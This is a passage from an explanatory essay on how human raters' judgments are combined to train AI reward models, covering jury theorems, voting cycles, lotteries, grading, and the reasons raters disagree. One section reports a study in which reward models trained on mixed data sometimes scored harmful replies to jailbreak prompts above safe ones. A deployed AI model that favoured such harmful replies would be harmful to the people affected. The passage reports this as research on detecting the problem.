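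The theorem also assumes that the model can score each prompt separately, but real reward models use one function for all prompts. If a thousand similar prompts each had one label per comparison, the function would fit them much as it would fit a thousand votes on a single prompt, and Red would come first again.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental" and attribute it to tight budgets for labels. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per comparison take a majority vote on each pair before training. If the reward model's scores are unrestricted, it then follows the Copeland rule, and Blue comes first because it wins two majority votes and Red wins one. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects already take such votes. The drawback is that a majority of 51% then counts as much as a unanimous one.

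### Can a better model fit a cycle?

A scoring function cannot fit some disagreements exactly. In the earlier cycle of x, y and z, two thirds of the group preferred each option to the next, so an exact fit would require each option to score log 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than the next. That is impossible because the score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair.

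Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle like this to split a reward model's excess loss (the gap between its loss and the loss of perfect predictions) into two parts. The embedding loss arises because the model's features fail to distinguish responses that raters treat differently, and the agreement cost arises because no scores fit the preferences that the features reveal.

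A model that cannot distinguish x, y and z also predicts an even split, and its excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it embedding loss. With features that distinguish them perfectly, the model has the same excess loss, but all of it is agreement cost.

In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot responses, Dong and colleagues found that embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as they used more detailed features. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone can't explain why the total rose beyond that level. If the score could be any function of the features, it could leave out the new ones, and the total would be no higher than before. The rise presumably reflects limits on the scoring function or the amount of data.

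### Choosing by lottery

When majority preferences form a cycle, any ranking must contradict at least one of them. A maximal lottery avoids a ranking by giving each option a probability. The probabilities are set so that, against any single option, the lottery's pick gets at least as many votes on average as that option. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, which means Blue in the color example.

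In the earlier vote on crime policy, 60 voters preferred hiring police to longer sentences by 6 votes, longer sentences to training former convicts by 24, and training to police by 10. In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery therefore picks police with probability 24/40, or 0.60, longer sentences with probability 0.25 and training with probability 0.15. Against longer sentences, it wins by 6 votes 60% of the time and loses by 24 votes 15% of the time, so its expected margin is zero, as it is against the other two policies.

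Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models. The developer trains a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely a random rater is to prefer one to the other, without scoring either separately. Two language models then compete to write the response that raters would prefer. Training moves them toward an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own behavior. In practice, a single model usually competes against versions of itself. For one prompt with a limited set of responses, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, unless the developer penalizes departures from the original model.

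Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a method of this kind on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They generated 2,048 artificial comparisons of colors from the preferences of the five raters. After standard training with a reward model, the language model almost always answered Red, but it answered Blue when the researchers left Green out of the data. After training with the game-based method, it answered Blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a symmetric cycle, the model trained with the game-based method gave each color about a third of the time, while the model trained the standard way settled on one color.

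Halpern and colleagues report another argument for lotteries, based on how much raters value the responses on average. Comparisons don't show how strongly raters prefer one response to another, so any method that uses them can miss the response with the highest average value. When raters' choices depend sharply on their values, the maximal lottery has the best worst-case guarantee that any method can have using anonymous comparisons. The Borda winner's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

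### Following the majority and finding the right answer

None of these results about majorities assumes that any response is correct. Suppose the correct order is Blue, Red, Green. A randomly drawn rater is then right with probability 0.6 about Red and Blue, 0.6 about Blue and Green, and 1 about Red and Green. These probabilities satisfy the condition for Condorcet's pairwise method, which finds Blue if the group is large enough. A reward model fitted to all the individual choices still ranks Red first, however many raters there are.

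Such a pattern could arise if Red was a polished explanation, Green was the same explanation with an obvious mistake, and Blue was a terse but better answer. Raters would easily see that Red was better than Green but find it harder to judge either against Blue. Competence above one half on every pair is therefore not enough for the standard reward model. It is enough if the better of any two responses also does at least as well as the other against every third response. Blue doesn't meet this condition, because it is better than Red but beats Green less often than Red does.

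If Red is the best answer instead, 60% of raters are wrong when they compare Red with Blue. Majority votes and maximal lotteries become more certain to pick Blue as the group grows, while the reward model correctly ranks Red first. The earlier calculation with five raters showed that Red can also be more likely to be the best option when raters' competence is low.

The crime vote shows the difference between the two goals more clearly. If the policies had a correct order and each voter judged every pair independently with a competence of 0.6, longer sentences would be the best policy with probability of about 0.84 and police with probability 0.16. The Borda rule picks longer sentences, but the maximal lottery picks them only a quarter of the time, and its choice is the best policy with probability of about 0.31.

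## Do scores and grades have a jury theorem of their own?

Raters who score responses from 1 to 7 can judge each response on its own, which avoids two problems with voting. Group scores, such as averages, put the responses in order, so the result cannot be a cycle. A near-copy of a response also takes no support from the original, because raters can give both a high score. But the group can be right only if each response has a correct score and the raters' errors cancel out. The conditions for errors to cancel depend on whether the group uses the average or the median.

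### The average

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem for groups that estimate a number, such as the inflation rate. If people's estimates are independent, follow the same probability distribution and equal the true value on average, the law of large numbers implies that the group's average converges to the true value as the group grows.

For example, a response deserves a 5, and raters' errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard deviation of the group's average is 1.5/√n, which is 0.5 points for nine raters and 0.15 for 100. If the errors average half a point too high instead, the group's average converges to 5.5. Its expected squared distance from the truth is

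bias² + variance/n

where the bias is the average error and n is the number of raters. With a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 2.25, this comes to 2.5 for one rater and 0.27 for 100, and it never falls below 0.25.

A jury theorem for scores therefore depends mostly on the condition that errors average out to zero, which the encyclopedia calls both essential and suspicious. The other conditions can be relaxed. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a general result for both votes and estimates that allows correlated voters if their average covariance becomes small as the group grows. Under Condorcet's theorem, a large majority is almost certain to be right whether each voter's competence is 0.6 or 0.9, but any bias that raters share remains in their average.

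A bias that raises every score equally doesn't matter to a developer who only wants to rank responses, but a bias toward some feature of the text can change the ranking. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that an increase of one standard deviation in a response's length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, after accounting for the prompt, the model and the response's position. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points. Longer responses may be more useful, so these figures don't measure error. But if raters overrate length itself, hiring more of them won't correct the bias.

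### The median

Grades such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no obvious distances between them, so it is unclear what their average would mean. The median, the middle grade when all the grades are in order, needs only that order. *Democracy without Enlightenment* (Morreau 2020) proves a jury theorem for median grading. The theorem assumes that raters grade independently and all have the same probabilities of grading too low, correctly or too high. If the gap between the two error probabilities is smaller than the probability of a correct grade, each added pair of raters makes the median more likely to be correct, and this probability approaches 1.

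The condition means that the probability of grading too low and the probability of grading too high are both less than one half. Let u be the probability of grading too low, c of grading correctly and o of grading too high, so that u + c + o = 1. If o is larger than u, the condition is o − u < c. Adding u to both sides gives o < u + c = 1 − o, so o must be less than one half. The same steps apply to u if it is the larger of the two.

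This form also shows why the theorem is true. With an odd number of raters, the median is too high only if more than half of the grades are too high. In a large group, that share settles near o, so if o is below one half, the median is very unlikely to be too high. The same reasoning applies to a median that is too low.

In both cases below, a single rater is right only 30% of the time. The table gives the probability that the median is correct.

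| Too low, correct, too high | 1 rater | 3 raters | 11 raters | 51 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.432 | 0.675 | 0.925 | 0.979 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.300 | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

In the first case, the gap between the errors is 0.1, which is below 0.3, so the median becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. In the second, the gap is 0.5, and the median of a large group is almost certain to be too high. The median of three raters is still slightly more likely to be right than a single rater, so a small trial could mislead a developer about how a larger panel would perform.

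In the first case, plurality voting would fail if all the raters who grade too high chose the same grade, because that grade would get 40% of the votes and the correct one 30%. The median succeeds because errors in opposite directions offset each other. This works even when individual raters are rarely right. If they grade too low and too high with probability 0.48 each, and correctly with probability 0.04, the probability that the median is correct still approaches 1 as the number of raters grows. It does so slowly, though, reaching about 0.31 with 101 raters and 0.79 with 1,001.

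### When the average, the median and the majority disagree

The average depends on the size of errors and the median only on their direction, so either can be right when the other is wrong. In the first case in the table, if every error is one grade, the average converges to a value 0.1 grades too high, while the median converges to the correct grade. The opposite happens if a response deserves a 5 and 60% of raters give it a 6, 20% a 5 and 20% a 2. The average is then 5, but the median is 6.

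Morreau argues that median grading can also find the truth where majority voting fails. Suppose response A deserves a 4 out of 5 and response B a 3, and there are equal numbers of three types of raters.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4 | 3 | A |
| Type 2 | 2 | 3 | B |
| Type 3 | 4 | 5 | B |
| Median | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.67 | B |

Two thirds of the raters are right about each response, so both medians are correct. But two thirds also prefer the worse response, because type 2 is wrong about A and type 3 is wrong about B. A rater ranks the two responses correctly only if they are right about both or their errors don't change the order.

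### The ends of the scale

If a response deserves the highest grade, nobody can grade it too high, so o is 0 and the theorem's condition becomes u < c. Median grading then requires each rater to be right more than half the time, as Condorcet's theorem does, and a competence of 0.3 is no longer enough. The same is true if a response deserves the lowest grade, because nobody can grade it too low.

The average does worse than the median at the ends of the scale, because errors there can go in only one direction and so cannot cancel out. If 70% of raters give a perfect response a 7 and the rest give it a 5, the median is 7 but the average converges to 6.4.

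Even correct medians may not help a developer choose between responses if several are at the top of the scale. In an experiment described below, people gave the top grade of 7 to a large share of responses from a small model from 2023. If three of four responses have a median grade of 7, those grades don't show which of the three is best.

### Does everyone mean the same by "4 out of 5"?

The theorem for grades assumes that each response has one correct grade. But one rater may give a 4 to any error-free response, while another saves it for nearly perfect ones. They can agree completely about a response and still give it different grades.

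Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The wisdom of collective grading*, show how this can mislead a group. Two experts, Queasy and Breezy, grade threats as "good chance", "tossup" or "unlikely". Queasy says "good chance" for any probability above 0.35. Breezy says it only from 0.6 and calls anything up to 0.38 "unlikely". They consider two threats, x and y:

- Queasy puts x at 0.36 and y at 0.62, and so grades both "good chance".
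- Breezy puts x at 0.61 and y at 0.37, and so grades x "good chance" and y "unlikely".

The combined grade is "good chance" for x and "tossup" for y, but the two estimates for y, 0.62 and 0.37, are slightly higher than the two for x, 0.61 and 0.36. The grades therefore rank x above y, although the experts collectively believe y is more likely.

Lyon and Morreau then simulated panels to test how much such differences matter. Each panel graded 100 events and used median grades to select the ten most probable. Panels whose members each had their own random thresholds did about as well as panels with shared, evenly spaced thresholds, and did better when there were only two or three grades. Panels that shared one randomly chosen set of thresholds usually did worst. Lyon and Morreau suggest that varied thresholds let a group make finer distinctions, because two events that get the same grade from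 one member may get different grades from another. They conclude that training people to use grades in the same way can be counterproductive if the shared standard is poor.

This result supports leaving raters some freedom, but it comes from a simulation in which members had unbiased estimates and every member graded every event. Raters of AI responses seldom see every response. If a lenient rater scores one response and a severe rater scores another, the responses' scores will partly reflect the difference in the raters' standards.

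Such differences can be large even among experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had specialists score Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, with reference paintings illustrating the levels throughout. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Three panels scored different sets of paintings, so the paintings may explain some of this spread.

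Statistical methods can correct for severity if raters' assignments overlap. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, recommend Rasch measurement, which estimates each rater's severity separately from the items' qualities. They applied it to ratings of hate speech and found that language models differed from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale. But overlap shows only how severe raters are relative to one another, so the scores alone cannot show whether all the raters are too lenient.

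The design of the scale also affects ratings, at least when the raters are language models. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing one element of the scale moved about 20% of texts into a different category.

### Do scores and comparisons agree?

If raters judge the same quality when they score responses as when they compare them, the response with the higher score should usually win a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them in pairs and could call them equal. The researchers combined three workers' judgments for each item and converted the scores into comparisons. The scores and the direct comparisons gave the same result for only 40.6% of pairs.

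| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favor the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| Only one format gives a tie | 45.0% |
| The formats favor opposite responses | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time. Overall agreement is still low. Two unrelated formats with the same shares of wins and ties would have agreed on 33% of pairs.

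Some of this is ordinary noise, especially since different people worked in each format. Even one person's choices can change when a comparison is repeated, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Combining three workers' judgments should reduce such noise, but the 34% alone does not prove that the formats measure different things.

Two further findings make this more likely. When workers scored two responses together, their scores for 58% of pairs implied a different result than separate scores did, although the scale was the same. Workers also gave different reasons when comparing than when scoring. In one case, those who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored them penalized the denser one for not following the instructions.

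The format also affected which training method seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both collected from a language model, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-based reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the score-based one raised it by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the comparison-based model and 5.0 for the score-based one.

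To remove one source of doubt, Zhao and colleagues had the same 15 experts both score the same paintings and compare them directly. Agreement among the experts' rankings, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42.4% of direct comparisons, but their scores implied a unanimous result for only 28.7% of the same pairs. The experts always scored first, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped them with the comparisons.

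Higher agreement could also come from a shared bias, so Zhao and colleagues checked the rankings against three broad levels of quality that experts had agreed on in discussion. Comparisons put paintings from the three levels in the right order 92% of the time, and scores did so 86% of the time. This supports comparisons, although the standard was itself expert opinion. Comparisons also took about 108 of the 115 hours of work, and they could not show whether a painting was good or only better than the others.

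### Judging side by side and judging alone

Psychologists have studied a similar effect since the 1990s. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students how much they would pay for used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller dictionary offered more. Everyone answered in dollars, so a change of scale cannot explain the reversal.

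Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. The easy attribute therefore has more influence in separate evaluation. Hsee tested this prediction with two job candidates, one with better grades and the other with more experience in an unfamiliar programming language. Students said they had a clearer idea of what the grades meant. As predicted, they offered higher pay to the candidate with better grades when each student saw only one candidate, and to the experienced candidate when each saw both. A later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues describes more such reversals.

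The same could happen with two explanations of a tax deduction. Suppose one is clumsily laid out but covers every exception, and the other is neat but leaves out half of them. A rater who sees only the neat one may not notice that anything is missing. Seeing both reveals the omission, but it may also draw attention to a difference that hardly matters, such as length.

### What does a reversal show?

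Suppose a large panel gives response A a median score of 4 and response B a median score of 5, but 60% of raters prefer A in a direct comparison. If the developer intends both methods to measure the same quality, at least one result is wrong about which response has more of it. Adding raters reduces the sampling error in each result but doesn't show which one is correct.

When the median score and the majority preference favor different responses, the cause may be how the developer combines the judgments. This was so in the example with three types of rater, where everyone's scores matched their preferences. To find out whether the format changes people's judgments, a developer has to compare the same person's answers in both formats, and have people repeat each format to measure how much their answers vary by chance.

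If individual judgments do reverse between formats, at least one format measures something other than the intended quality. Sometimes we can tell which one by logic alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with those 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Separate evaluation produced the wrong ranking, because the owner of the larger set could throw away the broken pieces and still have more. Two responses about basic income rarely differ in such a simple way. A developer then needs outside evidence about the responses, and has to decide whether to aim for a response that satisfies a reader who sees nothing else or one that a reader would choose after seeing the alternatives.

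## Do raters answer the same question?

Suppose two raters compare responses A and B to the prompt about universal basic income. One prefers A, which sets out both sides and draws no conclusion. The other prefers B, which cites trials and concludes that the policy would probably help. One of them may have made a mistake, and Condorcet designed his theorem for that case. But they may also have understood the task differently, and then both could be right. A rater's reading is how the rater understands the prompt, its context and the criterion, and it determines which question the rater answers.

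### One prompt, several questions

Raters can't tell from the prompt who wrote it. A rater who pictures a student preparing for a debate has reason to choose A, while one who pictures a voter looking for a conclusion has reason to choose B. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe rating as inferring an intent from the prompt and then judging which response serves it better. One of their test prompts is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins and the history of the dish suits someone taking a nutrition class, while an essay about restaurant sales suits someone entering a business competition.

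Raters who picture the same user may still interpret the criterion differently. "Helpful" could mean that a response answers the question asked, which favors B, or that it leaves the user better able to judge the issue, which favors A. "Harmful" is also ambiguous. Response C argues that a basic income would discourage work, which one rater may take as an insult to people on benefits and another as a normal contribution to the debate. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that leaves open whether a response may quote such language to teach people about it.

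Raters who share a list of criteria can still weigh them differently. Suppose two raters both give response A 9 points for balance and 5 for directness, and give response B 5 and 8. A rater who weighs the two criteria equally scores A at 7 and B at 6.5. A rater who puts 70% of the weight on directness scores A at 6.2 and B at 7.1. The first prefers A and the second prefers B, even though they agree on how balanced and direct each response is. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. The best reply depends on how a rater ranks accuracy, referring people to experts and sparing them anxiety.

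Finally, raters may differ on whose judgment to give. One rater may find B more convincing but choose A because the company probably wants its assistant to stay out of politics. Another may report a personal preference, and a third may guess which response most people would consider fair.

All of these differ from an error on a shared question. If B cites a trial that never took place, and both raters want accurate answers for the same user, the rater who misses the fabrication is wrong by their own standard. Pointing it out would probably change that rater's mind, but it would not settle a disagreement about whether the user wanted a conclusion. A reading can also be mistaken if the developer's instructions are clear and a rater overlooks them, though that rater may still answer the question as they understood it well.

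### Whose judgment should a rater give?

Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer might intend for raters. Under the extension model, raters apply the developer's own beliefs or preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they supply independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Under the authority model, their decision gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, much as a legislature's decision does. Coyne argues that a single rater has no such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be guided by them.

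The wording of an instruction can suggest one role or another. The table adapts Coyne's examples to the basic-income prompt.

| Role | Instruction that suggests it | What would make an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which response best fits our company's policy? | The developer's own judgment |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know about economics, which response is more accurate? | The facts about basic income |
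| Evidence about a community | Which response would most people consider fair? | What people in that community think |
| Authority | As a representative of the public, how do you think the assistant should answer? | Nothing independent of the group's decision |

The last column matters for any jury theorem. The extension model has a correctness standard, which is what the developer would have chosen and has nothing to do with economics. A rater's competence is the probability of making that choice. The authority model has no separate standard, so competence has no meaning, as on the procedural view of voting.

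Raters can have more than one role on a single prompt. Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy and the authority model for whether a language model should take a stance on a political controversy. For the basic income prompt, the evidence model would cover whether B describes the trials correctly, and the authority model would cover whether the assistant should draw a conclusion. Coyne therefore proposes collecting judgments on different qualities separately.

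Coyne expects "fragmentation" when instructions don't make raters' role clear. Some raters would try to match the developer's preferences, others would try to track an independent standard, and others would decide for themselves, so the reward model would receive a mixture of all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This is plausible but still a hypothesis, and Coyne calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters' approach to the task.

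### Two sets of instructions from 2022

Coyne's main example of the extension model is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They screened labelers partly by agreement with their own rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

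Their instructions were meant to settle several of the differences described above. Labelers had to infer what the writer of the prompt wanted and skip prompts where the task was very unclear. The instructions defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples, such as not assuming that "football" means American football. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness came before helpfulness for most tasks. The exception was a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, on a topic that was not high-stakes.

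The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first during training, but not in the final evaluation. A labeler who followed the instructions would choose the reply that complied with a dangerous request during training and a refusal in the final evaluation. Neither choice would be an error, but a researcher who compared the two sets of labels without knowing that the instructions had changed might conclude that the labeler was unreliable.

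The instructions also left some doubt about whose point of view to take. Labelers had to follow the user's intention and consider harm to the people affected. In borderline cases, they had to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. These perspectives usually lead to the same choice, but a labeler who likes blunt answers and pictures a nervous user would have to choose between them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that labelers might misjudge what users wanted because they had not written the prompts. The researchers also stopped asking labelers whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering took too much speculation about how somebody would use it. They replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violent content.

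Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in its project of the same year, leaving workers to interpret "helpful" and "harmful" themselves. Coyne classes this as the evidence model, since the researchers hoped to learn from the workers' varied judgments. But Anthropic did tell workers explicitly that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only honest responses. The researchers still noticed that workers often preferred responses with broken web links. Given that instruction, this looks more like a mistake in answering a shared question than a different interpretation of it.

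OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's detailed instructions raised agreement, because the two figures compare different groups of people and the prompts were different too. Another reason for caution is that a second group of OpenAI labelers, who had not gone through the screening test, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did.

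### Hidden context

A reward model normally receives the prompt and the response, but not how the rater interpreted them. That interpretation is therefore part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which also includes the rater's identity and facts the rater could see but the model could not. They count random lapses too, and represent them as unseen variables that affect a choice.

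They tested a case where the hidden context is which question the raters were answering. They trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons from 2022, one on its harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both sets combined, without labels showing which set each comparison came from.

They then gave the reward models pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe, to "jailbreaks", prompts that people write to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. They also checked how often each model agreed with raters about which of two responses to an ordinary request was more helpful.

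| Training data | Harmful reply to a jailbreak gets the higher score | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained only on harmlessness did no better than chance at identifying a helpful response. The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs. A complete answer to a dangerous request is helpful in one sense, and the combined model had no way to determine when that sense applied.

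To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters prefer A 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, this falls to 64%. Training widens the range for responses on which the comparisons are inconsistent.

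They summarized the result as r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. The rest comes from the spread of scores for each response. The value was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two together. The method therefore detected that the combined data contained answers to two questions, although nobody had labeled which answers belonged to which question.

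However, r² would also fall if raters became careless, because random lapses widen the ranges too. The researchers could interpret the drop to 0.53 because they knew what they had mixed. A developer who found 0.53 in an unfamiliar dataset would know that something besides the text affected the ratings, but not whether it was a second reading or poor work.

The ranges can be useful even if their cause is unknown. When the researchers used a score near the bottom of each response's range, one of their models rated the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of pairs instead of 32.1%, and its accuracy on helpfulness did not change.

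### What do raters disagree about?

Most datasets do not record which question a rater had in mind, so researchers have to infer it from the judgments. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged the same responses. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters favored different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

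The researchers then examined samples of these pairs by hand and sorted the disagreements into ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows different tasks | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
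| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program) shows how a task can be unclear. One response described the server's strengths in a first-person introduction, and the other displayed the line where a user would type a command. Each fits a reasonable reading of the prompt.

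Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their table supports only the weaker conclusion that most of these pairs contain a difference about which reasonable people could disagree. In one of their examples, one response has 356 words and the other has 53, so length is a likely cause of the disagreement. But a rater might have chosen the short one out of haste, and a researcher couldn't tell that from the pair. Sorting the disagreements by cause was also partly a matter of judgment. Agreement among the three researchers who did the sorting was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

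These causes do not match one to one with the four ways raters' readings can differ. Raters who disagreed about technical difficulty probably pictured users with different backgrounds. A preference for short answers could come from picturing a hurried user, from a view about what "helpful" means, or from the rater's own taste. The row for errors undercounts them, because raters who all miss the same invented fact will agree, and their pair will not appear in the sample.

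Buyl and colleagues studied how raters weigh criteria. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had the language model GPT-4o judge which of two responses followed each principle better. They called it a consensus when at least one principle favored a response and none favored the other. In 15–20% of pairs the principles conflicted, so a rater had to decide which mattered more. No principle won every conflict, but in Anthropic's harmlessness data raters tended to favor rejecting conspiracy theories and avoiding racism, and they gave "be helpful" a low priority.

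The same researchers found that when there was a consensus, raters went against it in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness data. In a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.0% to 20.0% of cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) instead describes them as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles.

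Neither description fits well, because the 21 principles came from a different project and the raters did not work from them. The consensus also came from GPT-4o's reading of the principles. When Buyl and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its overall preference, it went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, while another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so in 9.3% of the harmlessness data. The 28.9% therefore includes both ordinary errors and differences between the raters' criteria and GPT-4o's.

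The PKU data offer a cleaner comparison, because people judged the same kind of pairs of responses for overall preference and for safety. Buyl and colleagues worked out a ranking of the principles from each set of choices. The two rankings put 32% of all pairs of principles in opposite orders, so changing the question changed the priorities considerably.

### What does an agreement rate leave open?

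As calculated earlier, an agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with high competence, low competence or no correct answer at all. We also can't tell from an agreement rate whether raters interpret the question the same way. Suppose that everyone in one group pictures a student who needs both sides of the basic-income debate, but they are careless and each chooses A with probability 0.75. In a second group, 75% of raters picture the student and choose A with probability 0.95, while 25% picture a voter who wants a conclusion and choose A with probability 0.15. A randomly drawn rater from the second group also chooses A with probability 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.75. In both groups, two randomly drawn raters agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

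| Measurement | One reading, many errors | Two readings, few errors |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| One rater gives the same answer twice | 62.5% | 86.5% |
| Two raters agree after learning that the user is a student | 62.5% | 90.5% |

Collecting more single judgments would never tell the two groups apart. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 65% from earlier studies of pairwise ratings, close to the figure in the first row. Low agreement may not be a bad sign. Coyne notes that agreement is a sensible check if raters should match the developer or report a fact, but not if they should represent a divided public.

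Looking at which items raters disagree on is of limited help in telling whether they are answering the same question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers 14 studies in which people had classified texts. The researchers set aside one of three human judgments and called a text clear if the other two matched and ambiguous if they did not. Language models agreed with the set-aside judgment much less often on the ambiguous texts. The researchers infer that much of the disagreement reflects ambiguity in the texts or in the instructions for classifying them, rather than errors peculiar to the models. But people can also disagree about a text because it is difficult. If a tax question has one correct answer that few raters know, both people and language models will disagree about it even if they all read it the same way.

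### Repeating judgments

A better test, suggested by the second row of the table, is to have raters judge the same item more than once and compare how often they contradict themselves with how often they contradict one another. Raters who make random errors will do both about equally often, while raters with different but stable readings will mostly repeat their own answers. If each rater's repeated judgments are independent, the gap between the two rates is exactly twice the variance of the raters' probabilities of choosing A. In the second group, that variance is 0.75 × 0.25 × (0.95 − 0.15)² = 0.12, so the gap is 24 percentage points.

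The 68% consistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that random variation can be large. To estimate how much stable disagreement there is, a researcher has to compare such a figure with agreement between different people on the same items. People may also remember their first answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

A large gap still doesn't prove that readings differ, because some errors are stable. If a quarter of raters believe a false story about a basic-income trial, they will make the same mistake every time. That disagreement should disappear if all the raters learn what happened in the trial, but not if they learn only who the user is.

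### Looking for patterns and asking for reasons

With enough ratings from each person, researchers can look for the rules behind that person's ratings. Oesterling and colleagues used a dataset in which 123 people had each rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They listed features of each conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the model changing the subject. For each rater, they found simple combinations of features that predicted an "unsafe" label, then compared these rules with rules derived from experts' labels.

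This revealed several ways in which raters had departed from the experts:

- Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the model replied safely. The task was to judge only the model's response, so they had misunderstood it.
- Others objected when the model changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The instructions did not settle whether changing the subject was enough.
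- Some objected to friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which the instructions did not clearly cover either.

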